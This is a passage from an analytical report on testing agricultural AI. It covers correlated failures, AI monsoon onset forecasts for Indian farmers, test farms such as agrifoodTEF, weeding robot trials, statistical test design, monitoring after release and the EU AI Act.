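Some parts of the argument are weaker. A single faulty soil probe harms one farm, so a sensor error affects many farms only if their probes share a fault, such as one from a bad factory batch or a software update. Two companies that both use PyTorch can still train quite different models on different data, so a shared platform seems more likely to spread an attack than an accidental overdose. A shared supplier, training set or dosing model would be more dangerous.

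Nobody appears to have documented a case in which one model error caused many farms to over-fertilise. The storm shows that a fault in something farms share can disrupt a whole region within hours, but that fault was in a signal and was obvious. An overdose of nitrogen might go unnoticed until someone tested the water. However, a shared system is easier to repair, because one correction reaches every farm. Farms without AI can also make the same mistake if they all follow the same adviser.

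### Backups and what they cost

A backup is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main system. Using more satellite constellations helps because a receiver can discard the worst signals, but all the signals cross the same ionosphere. Cameras don't depend on the ionosphere and can follow rows that have already come up, but there are no rows at planting, and cameras have trouble with dust and unfamiliar fields. Griffin and colleagues also suggest fixed ground transmitters for high-value crops, but these would be expensive to install across ordinary maize land.

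The older fallback was a mechanical marker arm, which scratched a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. Farmdoc daily explains that satellite guidance allowed manufacturers to drop the arms and build wider planters. Bringing the arms back would mean narrower machines and slower planting every year. A manual mode on existing planters would slow planting less, but the driver would have to steer straight without markers, and a driverless machine may have no driver nearby to take over.

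Griffin and colleagues found storms of at least G4 strength during peak maize planting in only two years since 2000 (2005 and 2024). A loss of $16,500 in two of 25 seasons averages about $1,300 a year. With a 12-row planter and a one-week delay, the Illinois loss is about $2,070 per bad season, or an average of $165 a year. These figures leave out spraying, harvest and other crops, but they suggest why few farmers would buy a second guidance system just for storms. MPR News reported in June 2026 that there had been no widespread upgrades.

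Warning farmers is a cheaper safeguard. Forecasters had alerted airlines and power companies before the storm but didn't know how it would affect farmers. In Space.com's *How the sun threatens your nuts*, Griffin proposes adding space weather to the weather apps farmers already use, and an alert in the cab when the position reading can't be trusted. A forecast wouldn't save much planting time, because most farms are already working at full capacity in May. But it would spare farmers hours of looking for a broken part, and a reliable alert could stop a driverless machine before it left the field. Manufacturers can test the alert before release by replaying signals recorded during a storm to a receiver and checking that the machine stops.

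Buying from different suppliers protects a region against one company's mistake. If four suppliers each serve 250 of the 1,000 farms and fail independently, the chance that all the farms fail together drops from 1% to one in 100 million. The expected number of failed farms is still ten, and the chance that at least one supplier fails rises to 3.9%. GRDC's *Spray application manual* also notes that one maker's base station generally can't communicate with another's receivers, so neighbours with different brands may need separate stations. Using several suppliers would have done little against the storm, which affected every brand.

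Staggered updates limit the harm from software errors. A developer could send a new dosing model to 20 farms first and to the other 980 a few weeks later. If a fault shows up in those weeks, it affects only the first 20 farms, though they should get compensation for the risk. The others have to wait for improvements, including security fixes. A few weeks is too short for the effects of excess nitrogen to show, so the developer should compare the new model's recommended doses with the old model's before anyone spreads the fertiliser.

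## Monsoon forecasts tested before they reached Indian farmers

In the summer of 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent farmers weekly text messages giving the chances that steady monsoon rain would start in their area over the next four weeks. The forecasts came partly from AI weather models, which researchers had first tested on decades of past monsoons. A systematic error could have misled farmers in 13 states at once, a shared failure like the one the solar storm caused.

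The ministry sent forecast messages to about 38 million farmers, according to both a paper by the forecast's designers, *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026), and a ministry statement reported in Sakshi Post's *AI-based weather forecasting*. Fewer farmers may have read the messages. A University of Chicago group led the choice of models, working with two Indian institutes and the University of California, Berkeley. The nonprofit Precision Development says in *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) that it led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers.

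### Rain that starts and then stops

About 55% of India's sown land is irrigated, according to Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level to help farmers plan*. On the rest, farmers sow when the monsoon arrives. A few wet days can make seeds sprout, but if the rain then stops for two weeks, the seedlings can die. The farmer loses the seed, the labour and often the first fertiliser, and must sow again with less of the season left. Farmers who wait until the rain is certain also have a shorter season.

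The India Meteorological Department (IMD) has long forecast when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. But as Aitken and colleagues point out, that date has little correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere. They needed a local definition of onset that leaves out false starts, and adapted one from earlier agricultural research. Onset is the first day of the first wet spell that meets three conditions:

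- Its rainfall over five days at least matches a typical five-day wet spell in that place.
- No ten-day period in the next 30 days brings less than 5 mm of rain in total.
- The IMD has already declared that the monsoon has reached Kerala.

Under the second condition, a very wet first week of June followed by 12 dry days doesn't count as onset. But this condition makes onset much harder to forecast, because a forecast 15 days ahead requires rainfall predictions for 45 days. Current AI weather models have no useful skill at that range.

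### Seven models on past monsoons

An AI weather model is trained on a reconstruction of past global weather to predict the atmosphere a short time ahead, often six hours. It then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models and the conventional physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

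Most of the AI models had trained on weather from 1979 to about 2018, so the main test used 2019 to 2024. Those six years include only six monsoon onsets for each place, so the researchers also tested the models on 1965 to 1978, which India's rain gauges cover and most of the models had not trained on. Forecasts for the earlier period start from less accurate data because there were few weather satellites then.

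They started a forecast twice a week from early May, whether or not onset was near. A test that starts only a few days before a known onset can't show how often a model predicts onset too early. For this comparison they defined onset more simply, as the first wet spell after 2 June, which removes about 74% of false starts but can't recognise an onset in May. The baseline was the average onset date in each area since 1901.

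In India's core monsoon zone, most models predicted the onset up to 15 days ahead about two days more accurately than the average onset date did, and they missed fewer onsets. But their false-alarm rates were similar to those of the average date, and farmers can lose their seed if they sow on a false alarm. At 16 to 30 days, most models did no better than the average date. The conventional model and GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, kept some skill to about three weeks. The models that gave probabilities were generally overconfident.

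The researchers chose two AI models for the forecasts. ECMWF's AIFS learned entirely from data, while Google's NeuralGCM combines physical equations with neural networks for small-scale processes such as clouds. Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was consistently best, so their benchmark doesn't support the claim in the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* that these two "consistently outperformed" the other AI and conventional models. The conventional model beat NeuralGCM on one of the main probability scores, and the researchers rejected another AI model, GenCast, because it was too slow to test on enough past years.

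They also left out areas where dry spells often follow the first rains, and areas where onset dates vary a lot over short distances. This was a sensible precaution, but it left some of the farmers most exposed to false starts without a forecast. Good results in the chosen areas are weak evidence of how the method would do in the others.

### A baseline that includes what farmers can see

An average date is too easy to beat late in the season. If onset usually comes in mid-June and the fields are still dry on 26 June, every farmer can see that it hasn't happened yet. Aitken and colleagues therefore built a baseline that updates the historical odds each week:

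P(onset next week | no onset yet) = P(onset next week) / P(no onset yet)

In one area at about 18°N, the historical chance of monsoon onset in the week after 26 June is 9%. Onset comes later than 26 June in about 21% of years, so if the monsoon has not arrived by that date, the chance that it arrives in the following week is 0.09 / 0.21, or roughly 42%. A farmer who believed a model's forecast of 30% would then be worse informed than one who remembered past years, even though 30% is well above the historical 9%.

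Aitken and colleagues set a rule that a forecast must beat this updated baseline before anyone sends it out. The AI models on their own failed this test for forecasts more than a week ahead, so the researchers combined AIFS and NeuralGCM with the baseline, using a regression that gives a probability for each of the next four weeks and for any later date. Its inputs are the historical odds and, for each AI model, the wettest five days and the driest ten days it predicts in each week. To account for the 30-day dry-spell condition, which the AI models can't forecast directly, the regression gives a predicted wet spell more weight at a time of year when such spells usually last.

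The researchers tested the blend by fitting it on all but one of the years from 2000 to 2024, scoring it on the year left out, and repeating this for every year. Their main measure was the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), added up over the possible weeks. One week ahead, the blend's score was about 15% better than the updated baseline's. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted to four weeks. For 1965 to 1978, it was smaller and lasted to three weeks.

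These tests were not fully independent of the data used to build the system. Leaving 2010 out of the regression did not remove it from the training data of AIFS and NeuralGCM. Neither model had trained on the years 1965 to 1978, but the researchers had used those years in the benchmark that helped them choose the two models. They argue that both biases are probably small, partly because the models did not perform noticeably better in their training years. The 2025 season was the first that had not been used to build the system.

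### When a probability justifies sowing

Let p be the chance that the current rain is the true onset, C the cost of a failed sowing, and G the gain from sowing now instead of waiting. By the same reasoning as for spraying a possible weed, sowing now pays on average when

p > C / (C + G)

The table applies this rule to three farmers, with invented figures in rupees per hectare.

| Farmer | Cost of failure | Gain from sowing early | Sow if p is above |
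|---|---|---|---|
| Can irrigate through a dry spell | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Depends on rain | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Depends on rain, has no savings and counts a loss double | 12,000 | 4,000 | 75% |

If p is 45%, the first farmer should sow and the other two should wait. Given only the message "onset not expected", the first farmer would also wait, and give up an average of 0.45 × 4,000 − 0.55 × 1,000 = 1,250 rupees per hectare. This is why Aitken and colleagues recommend sending probabilities, as long as farmers understand them.

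An overconfident forecast can leave a farmer worse off than no forecast. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of true onset when it follows only 45% of the time. The second farmer would sow and lose an average of 0.55 × 6,000 − 0.45 × 4,000 = 1,500 rupees per hectare compared with waiting. The regression in the blend corrects such errors by matching the probabilities to how often onset actually followed.

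The messages gave the chance of onset in a given week, but once heavy rain arrives, a farmer wants to know whether it will last. Suppose the forecast chance of onset that week is 30%, and the chance of any large enough wet spell, lasting or not, is 50%. Once such a spell has arrived, the chance that it is the true onset is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. A farmer who compared the original 30% with the threshold would wait too often. A second message after the first heavy rain could give the updated figure.

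### How the forecasts did in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 season was a good test because the usual signals were misleading. The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, which suggested an early start elsewhere. On 29 May, its northward advance stopped for more than two weeks. The table shows Masiwal and colleagues' results for each of the two AI models on its own in the core monsoon zone that year. False alarms include onset forecasts that missed the date by more than three days in the shorter range or five days in the longer one.

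| Result in 2025 | Average date | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1–15 days ahead | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False-alarm rate, 1–15 days | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Onsets missed, 1–15 days | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| Average error, 16–30 days ahead | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False-alarm rate, 16–30 days | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Onsets missed, 16–30 days | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

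Both models were far better than the average date in the first two weeks. Beyond that, AIFS was worse than the average date on all three measures, while NeuralGCM was better on two and slightly worse on false alarms. The researchers used weather data that become available only after some days, so real-time forecasts could differ a little.

The blend that farmers received scored about 20% better than the historical odds without weekly updating. Aitken and colleagues explain that the blend was about as accurate as in a typical year, and that the gap was large because the pause made the historical odds unusually poor. They publicly archived each forecast as they produced it, so outsiders can check that nobody changed it afterwards.

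Getting the forecasts out in time was a bigger problem. The system divided the country into squares of 2° of latitude and longitude, each about the size of Denmark, and sent forecasts to 28 of them. In seven, the rains had already started under the farming definition before the first message went out. The researchers excluded these squares from the scores, which is a fair way to judge the model's accuracy, but farmers there still received a forecast for rains that had already begun. The other 21 squares shared the same pause, so the season is closer to one successful trial than to 21 separate ones.

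In 2026, the IMD launched its own system for 3,196 district subdivisions called blocks. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reports that the system combines AI with conventional models, issues a forecast every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, and also requires that no long dry spell follow the first rain. The minister gave its error as four days, but the report doesn't specify how far ahead that applies. The 2025 tests don't show how accurate this system is, because a forecast averaged over an area the size of Denmark can be right even if forecasts for many blocks inside it are wrong.

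The 2026 season was also difficult, because a late monsoon and erratic June rain shortened the time for sowing, according to *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026). The article reports that on 15 May the IMD forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May. Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026) reports that it arrived about five days beyond the forecast's four-day margin of error. This was the traditional Kerala forecast, so its error isn't evidence against the block forecasts. Nobody appears to have published a check of the block forecasts yet, though it would need only the archived forecasts and rain-gauge records.

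### What farmers did with the forecasts

Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, told the Chicago institute that the message had given him the confidence to switch to more lucrative crops. In the institute's article, the economist Michael Kremer, who helped lead the project, estimates that such forecasts likely earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. This is a projection, and the article gives no measured gains from 2025. The researchers planned to survey farmers to find out how many had read the messages and changed their plans. IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) reports that AI weather advisories were reaching 52.8 million farmers by August 2026, but the government had not comprehensively assessed AI's effects on farming.

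The best evidence of a benefit comes from an earlier experiment in about 250 villages in Telangana. The Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025), the Chicago group behind the project, reports that farmers who received an onset forecast a month ahead adjusted their planting investments, with substantial savings and losses averted. This supports onset forecasts in general, but the experiment used an earlier forecast, so it can't measure the benefit of the 2025 messages.

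Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should measure whether farmers change their decisions, because one season's income can be misleading. In their example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which happens one year in ten. In years when a drought is possible, a forecast puts the chance at 50%, and the farmer buys insurance. Average income falls from 90 to 89.7, so the forecast would look harmful in a trial that measured only income, even though the farmer never has a year with nothing.

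The argument works only if the probabilities are accurate and farmers understand them. The sesame farmer in Anhui also changed his decision because of an AI system's output. Researchers who survey farmers about changed decisions should therefore also compare the forecasts with the actual rainfall and, ideally, record failed sowings.

### Seasons worse than any in the test

Tests on past years can't cover a season worse than any in those years, and such seasons aren't especially rare. If the climate were stable and each year independent, there would be a 1 in 26 chance that next year's monsoon onset in a given place would be later than in all 25 test years, 2000 to 2024. The chance of this happening at least once in the next ten years would be 10 in 35, or 29%. A changing climate could raise that chance.

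Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI weather model, FourCastNet, handles storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from the data, then had the model forecast category 5 storms. It predicted ordinary weather about as well as before but could not forecast the strongest storms accurately. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Pedram Hassanzadeh also helped lead the monsoon project, so its designers knew about the problem.

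Later work supports this. A 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, listed in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), is titled "Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes". The records were for heat, cold and wind. The evidence for rain is more encouraging. One AI model forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall about a week ahead, which Sun and colleagues attribute to comparable storms from other regions in its training data.

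AI models can forecast rare weather poorly even when it isn't record-breaking. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the model Pangu-Weather beat conventional models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on storms that turned suddenly. Newer models have improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026) evaluated three leading AI models on 178 tropical cyclones, and the two operational ones outperformed the conventional ensemble by more near cyclones than they did worldwide. This doesn't overturn the earlier experiment, because a strong cyclone may still be within the range of the training data.

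The AI models may be able to draw on dry spells elsewhere in the world, but the historical part of the blend contains only local onset dates. That part is therefore least reliable when the rains are later than ever before. Another weakness is that AIFS doesn't use ocean temperatures, and the project ran NeuralGCM with the average ocean temperatures for the time of year. An El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that often weakens the monsoon, could therefore influence the forecast only through its effects on the atmosphere. *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India’s rain season begins under El Niño* (Sangomla, 2026) describes an El Niño threatening the 2026 monsoon.

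Developers could examine both weaknesses with the data they already have. The 2000–2024 test leaves out one year at a time, so the regression used to forecast a very late monsoon is still fitted on the other late ones. Leaving out the five years with the latest monsoons together would show how well the blend forecasts a monsoon later than any used to fit the regression. Refitting the regression takes little computing, but the AI models would still have been trained on most of those years. Scoring the El Niño years separately would show whether the missing ocean temperatures matter.

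Testing on seasons that never happened would require simulation. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona until a weather model produced a storm that followed a track like Hurricane Sandy's but was considerably more intense. A similar method might produce a monsoon that stalls for five weeks instead of three. Developers should confirm with a separate physics-based model that such a season is plausible, since an AI model could be wrong about the extremes being tested. They could then check whether the blend's probability of onset stays low through the fourth and fifth dry weeks, when the historical odds would push it up.

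## Test farms and digital sandboxes

In 2022, researchers proposed that developers first try new farm AI in "digital sandboxes", supervised sites that are part physical and part simulated. The sites would reproduce different kinds of farming, including crops, livestock, fish and horticulture. Specialists would check whether each system is precise and safe, and ethical hackers would try to break into it.

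Under the proposal, operators would share data on failed trials, with names removed, so that other developers could learn from them. New systems would then spread in stages. Governments could provide public farmland for the sites and temporarily exempt them from rules that would prevent experiments. The researchers wanted laws allowing a moratorium on systems that could do serious ecological damage, such as by over-fertilising large areas.

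Their precedent was biosafety, where researchers who modify organisms usually start in a sealed laboratory or greenhouse, then run a small field trial before commercial planting. The comparison works well for staged testing but less well for containment, because pollen from a modified plant can cross a fence on its own, while software spreads only when a company copies it and can then reach thousands of farms overnight.

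The proposal gives two existing examples. At Hands Free Hectare, a project of Harper Adams University in the UK, researchers test autonomous farm machinery. The AI Lab at Makerere University in Kampala uses machine learning to predict the spread of plant diseases. Hands Free Hectare fits the idea well, but the Kampala lab sounds more like a group that develops its own tools than a place where other developers' products can fail safely.

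The researchers also warned that risk assessment must not stifle innovation in farming, because farming is so basic to human wellbeing. They didn't specify how many sites or seasons a test needs, or how much damage is too much, and the value of a sandbox depends largely on those numbers.

### What the simulated half can test

Field tests are slow. *Co-modelling of Agricultural Robotic Systems* (2019) notes that engineers may have only a few months a year for full-scale tests and can harvest a crop only once. A simulator can repeat the same day as often as needed with one condition changed.

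*Agri-Sim* (2026) describes a simulated greenhouse with a two-armed harvesting robot. The robot completed the whole harvesting task in 43 of 50 trials, or 86%, though with so few trials the true rate could be from about 74% to 93%. A simulator like this can show when a robot gets lost or abandons a task. But it doesn't yet model plants that bend or the force of a gripper on a fruit, so damage such as torn stems and bruised tomatoes has to be measured on real plants. Its developers also haven't compared it with a physical robot.

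### Europe's test sites

The closest thing to the proposed sandboxes is agrifoodTEF, a European network of sites for testing AI and robots in farming and food. It has 34 partners in nine countries, and the European Commission puts the EU's contribution at €30 million over five years from January 2023. The catalogue lists more than 200 services, and partners have begun delivering over 50 of them. The network aims to help more than 5,000 innovators, at least three quarters of them small and medium-sized companies. That is about €6,000 of EU money per innovator. Other funding adds to this, but the budget seems unlikely to pay for several seasons of field trials per product.

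agrifoodTEF offers its services free or at a reduced price. A company describes its product, specialists design a test, and the company receives an independent report to show to customers, partners and investors. In Sweden, the research institute RISE offers companies free tests at a digital farming site in Uppsala and at AstaZero, a track for autonomous vehicles.

One Austrian service, agrifoodTEF's *Testing of weeding performance*, records the soil and weather and counts weeds and crop plants before and after the machine passes, so it measures direct crop damage as well as weed control. The tests normally run from April to June. In France, agrifoodTEF's *Qualification of Intelligent Weeding Technologies* offers a test bench that compares the plants a machine identified with those actually there and checks whether the tool reached its target. A test takes two to four weeks and can run all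 year regardless of the weather, but it leaves out the mud, dust and low sun that cause trouble on farms. INRAE's *Test to evaluate agricultural technologies with integrated AI via AgrifoodTEF* describes robot assessments at the same site that focus on safety functions, also under controlled conditions.

Customers have considerable influence over the test conditions. For the Austrian test, they can change the crop, the location and the number of repetitions. agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of Automatic Machines and Agricultural Robots* describes a protocol in which the customer agrees to the test period and the crop. This suits a developer who wants to investigate a known problem, but it is less useful to a farmer reading the test report, because a company can avoid the soil or growth stage in which it expects its machine to do badly.

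### What the network has published

agrifoodTEF's *Success Stories* page lists 22 results. Its *Optronia* account describes an Austrian spot sprayer that distinguishes plants from soil. The account puts the reduction in chemical use at "up to 90%" in one passage and "more than 90%" in another, but doesn't mention how weedy the field was, which is the main factor in the saving. It also claims consistent performance under diverse conditions without listing them.

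agrifoodTEF's *Spot-on for the Future* covers a sprayer from Farm-ING, another Austrian company. The testers recorded where the liquid landed and compared this with the intended targets, a method that could measure both missed weeds and needless spraying. The account gives neither figure, only a reduction in pesticide of up to 90%.

agrifoodTEF's *Autonomous Precision Spraying for Plant Nurseries* describes a better sequence of steps. A Belgian institute tested a robot's battery, drive and spray quality, and the manufacturer, Exobotic Technologies, then delivered the first machine to a single nursery in Sweden at the end of 2025. Starting with one customer limits the damage if something goes wrong. But the account gives no results for spray drift or damage to nursery plants.

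None of these three accounts reports a fault, as one would expect of success stories. The network's tests may well have found faults that only the customers know about. Confidentiality probably encourages companies to come forward, but it also prevents shared learning, which was a goal of the 2022 proposal. The network could publish anonymised fault reports once a year, listing the kind of machine, the conditions and what went wrong.

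Some tests look at other risks, which is worthwhile, but they don't check for ecological harm. *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future*, on the EU discussion site Futurium, describes a review of AgroWizard, a system that measures nursery trees by camera. Alongside the technical test, 25 people from industry, research and policy considered ethical, legal and social questions such as who controls the data.

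### Faults found before and after release

Outside these accounts, there are public examples of faults found before wide release. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that in preliminary field tests, GreenBot, an autonomous weed-control system for woody crops, had trouble detecting small plants in shade. Shade is normal under the tree canopies where the system is meant to work, and a test in open sunlight would have missed the problem. The article gives no detection rates.

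In a similar case listed in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Odd.Bot tested its weeding robot in carrots in 2023 while still finalising the design. Because targets for weed removal, capacity and crop damage had been set in advance, it was obvious that the robot didn't yet meet all of them.

Independent tests of more developed machines show why test plans should include soil conditions. Kimmel, Schumacher and colleagues tested six weeding systems at a German research station in June 2024 (*A comparative applied analysis of six robotic-assisted weeding systems in sugar beets*, 2025). Heavy rain after sowing had compacted the topsoil, and the weeds were large. A hoe with rotating finger weeders removed only 19% of the weeds within the crop row and buried 33% of the beets, although most recovered. Two camera-guided machines with blades that move in and out of the row, Farming GT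 and Robovator, removed up to about 80%, compared with 67% for herbicide over the whole plot.

This comparison probably overstates how well the hoes worked. The team counted weeds one day after hoeing but 14 days after spraying, so hoed weeds had no time to take root again and new ones had no time to emerge.

Farming GT also uprooted 5.5% of the beets, the highest loss in the trial. Kimmel and colleagues attribute this mostly to the soil crust around the plants rather than to the AI mistaking beets for weeds. If they are right, testing the image classifier alone would not have revealed the fault, because the machine could recognise a beet correctly and still uproot it.

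agrifoodTEF's *FarmingGT* describes the same robot as working efficiently on all terrains, and the network's list of results gives a capacity of up to 10 hectares a day. In the German trial, the robot moved at only 0.5 km/h. With a working width of 3 m, that covers 0.15 hectares an hour, or 3.6 hectares in 24 hours. To reach 10 hectares, it would have to go almost three times as fast, and Kimmel and colleagues think the low speed was the reason it buried so few beets. They tested a 2022 model, so a newer one may do better. But a test report should give crop damage and daily capacity at the same speed.

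*Comparing a camera-AI-controlled inter- and intrarow weeding system* (2025) reports a much larger loss in two field experiments in sugar beet, in 2022 and 2023. The AI weeder removed nearly 90% of the weeds within the row but damaged 25% of the crop on average. A simpler camera-guided hoe damaged at most 6%, though its weed control within the row ranged from 15% to 90%. If only weed control had been reported, the AI weeder could have looked like the better machine.

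### Designing a test that can find a failure

A good test covers combinations of conditions, since a machine may work on dry clay and on other soils in wet weather but fail on wet clay. Suppose a developer wants to test a fertiliser policy on four soils, in four kinds of weather, on three crops and with three sets of equipment. There are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations, so with four plots for each, the trial would need 576 plots.

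A well-chosen set of 16 combinations can include every pair of conditions, which cuts the trial to 64 plots. Wet weather, for example, still occurs with every soil, crop and set of equipment. But the set covers only 16 of the 48 combinations of soil, weather and crop, so it could miss a failure that requires all three, such as potatoes on sand in a wet year. The developer can run all 144 combinations in a simulator, then test those with the worst results in the field.

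The training data must not include data from the test farms or test years. This is harder to enforce on a test farm than in a published study, because developers want to fix what went wrong and try again. Once a developer has tuned a system on a farm, good results there are only weak evidence that it will work on other farms. Test site operators should therefore reserve some fields for testing only the final version.

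The operators also need to set limits on damage before the trial starts, because otherwise anyone can decide afterwards that the damage was acceptable. Kimmel and colleagues judged the loss of 5.5% of the beets economically acceptable, but they report no limit set beforehand. The limits below are examples that agronomists would have to adapt to the site.

| Harm | What to measure during the trial | Example of a limit |
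|---|---|---|
| Crop damage | Plants uprooted, buried or scorched | 2 percentage points more than with the usual method |
| Nitrate leaching | Nitrate left in the soil after harvest | 10 kg of nitrogen per hectare more than with the usual schedule |
| Weeds that escape | Weeds able to set seed at harvest | 25% more than with ordinary spraying |
| Loss of natural enemies | Ladybirds and parasitic wasps in traps | 10% fewer than with the usual method |
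| Falling groundwater | Water pumped over the season | The farm's share of what rain and rivers replace |

In the Arkansas soybean trial, the camera sprayer at its highest setting left 28% more seeding Palmer amaranth plants than ordinary spraying, so it would have narrowly failed the weed limit. At its lowest setting, it left about five times as many and would have clearly failed.

A trial can appear to meet such a limit only because it is too small to detect a breach. Suppose that nitrate after harvest varies from strip to strip with a standard deviation of 20 kg per hectare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 10 kg, using the usual 5% threshold, the trial needs about 50 strips under the AI policy and 50 under the usual schedule. With four of each, it would reliably detect only an increase of 35 kg or more. The developer should therefore have to show that the increase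 is below the limit, not just that the trial found no significant difference.

Shared methods for measuring such effects are still under development. FreshPlaza's *CTIFL launches Agroboscope project in partnership with RobAgri* describes a French programme to standardise tests of farm robots and a linked project called Stairs. INRAE has led Stairs since 2025, and the project also covers environmental impacts.

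### How many seasons a test needs

If a condition occurs in a share q of seasons, and each season is independent of the others, the chance that n seasons include it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A developer who tests for three years has only a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of seeing a drought that comes one year in ten.

| Seasons tested | One-in-five-year event | One-in-ten-year event | One-in-twenty-year event |
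|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 40% |
| 22 | 99% | 90% | 68% |

It takes 22 seasons to have a 90% chance of including a one-in-ten-year drought, by which time nobody would still be selling the product.

Even serious test programmes are much shorter. *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (Regnier, Avrin and colleagues, 2021) describes France's ROSE Challenge as the first competition in which an outside body tested robots that weed within the crop row under real, repeatable conditions. A presentation from ICT-AGRI-FOOD, a European research network, shows a trial run followed by three evaluation campaigns, all on one four-hectare site where the organisers planted both the crops and the weeds. Repeating the conditions made the comparison between robots fair, but it also made the robots less likely to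 meet the unexpected conditions needed to test for rare failures. *Smart Soybean Production in Brazil* (Kool, de Jonge and Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) reports four years of weed detection experiments, which would have had a 34% chance of including a one-in-ten-year drought.

Adding sites helps only if their weather differs. A hundred test farms in one valley all have the same three seasons, so the chance of a drought is still 27%. Eight regions with unrelated weather would provide 24 independent seasons in three years and a 92% chance of at least one drought, though the real figure would be lower because a European drought often covers several countries. agrifoodTEF has partners in nine countries and could organise such a test better than any single research station. However, a drought in Spain doesn't show how a machine would cope with dry peat in Denmark.

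Testers can create some weather conditions themselves. A shelter keeps rain off a plot, extra irrigation imitates a wet season, and late sowing exposes young plants to summer heat. Testers can also run software that only gives advice through decades of past weather in days, as with the Indian monsoon forecasts, or through simulated dry and wet seasons, as with the *AgriManager* policies. These methods are far better than hoping for a drought within three years, but they don't fully replace a real one, which also brings different pests, dust and cracked soil.

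To show with 95% confidence that a serious failure affects fewer than one farm in 20, a test needs 59 farms with no such failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. This calculation assumes that the farms are independent, which neighbours with the same weather and supplier are not.

### What a test farm can't show

Some damage happens too slowly for any practical test to detect directly. Suppose a field's soil holds 60 tonnes of carbon per hectare and a new practice removes 0.2 tonnes a year. If soil sampling is accurate to within 3 tonnes, the loss takes 15 years to exceed the error. Salt and compaction can build up just as slowly. A test can instead measure early signs, such as how much salt the irrigation water brings in and how much drains out, and use them to project how the soil will change.

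Other effects appear only when many farms use a system. If farms on 1% of a river's catchment try a fertiliser policy that leaches 30% more nitrate, and all the land leached equally before, the river's nitrate load rises by 0.3%, which is too little to detect among ordinary weekly changes. If every farm adopts the policy, the load rises by 30%. Testers therefore have to measure nitrate at the edge of the field and scale the result up to the whole catchment. This method is harder to apply to pesticide resistance, which spreads between farms, and to failures that affect many farms at once, like the one in the solar storm.

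Farmers also change how they work once they trust a machine. On a test farm, an agronomist watches every pass, but after two good seasons a farmer may stop walking the rows, as the sesame farmer in Anhui stopped consulting anyone else. Some farmers will choose the setting that saves the most herbicide. Testers can capture some of this behaviour by lending the system to ordinary farmers for a season without supervision, with an agreed limit on the area at risk.

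Farmers may end up using a version of the AI that never passed a field test, because each test takes a season and a developer may release several updates before the next harvest. Requiring a new field season for each update would block useful fixes. A better rule is to run every version on the same photographs, simulated seasons and recorded sensor data, and to repeat the field test if an update's doses or diagnoses differ by more than an agreed amount from those of the version that passed.

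### Monitoring after release

Monitoring customers' farms can find rare failures that test farms are likely to miss. If a fault affects one farm in 500 each season, a trial on 20 farms has only a 4% chance of encountering it. Among 1,000 customers, the chance of finding it in the first season is 86%, if the farms fail independently and someone notices the fault.

The second condition is harder to meet because a farmer will report a dead crop but probably not an extra 20 kg of nitrate in the subsoil. Developers therefore need to record what each system recommended and what the farmer actually applied, and someone independent should visit a random sample of farms. Taking 50 soil samples each autumn from farms that use the system, and 50 from similar farms that don't, would give early evidence about nitrate at modest cost. The comparison is needed because a wet autumn changes nitrate levels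 everywhere. Lakshminarayan and colleagues found no routine audits of this kind in the studies they reviewed.

Monitoring needs limits too, including a level of damage at which the developer withdraws the version. It also has to start early, because withdrawing the software won't remove resistant weeds that have already spread across a district. For harms like that, sampling in the first years should include checks for surviving weeds and their seeds.

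### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists hiring, education, credit and policing among its high-risk uses, but not agriculture. Farm AI can still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. That could include software that stops a driverless machine when someone steps in front of it. A leaf classifier, a farm chatbot or software that decides how much fertiliser to apply would normally not count as high-risk, even if it could damage thousands of fields. Tractors come under separate vehicle rules, and most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly. The EU has also been revising how the Act applies to machinery, so what counts as high-risk may have changed.

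Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents, which include serious harm to the environment. Some developers may therefore have to report ecological damage, but the Act doesn't require them to test for it beforehand.

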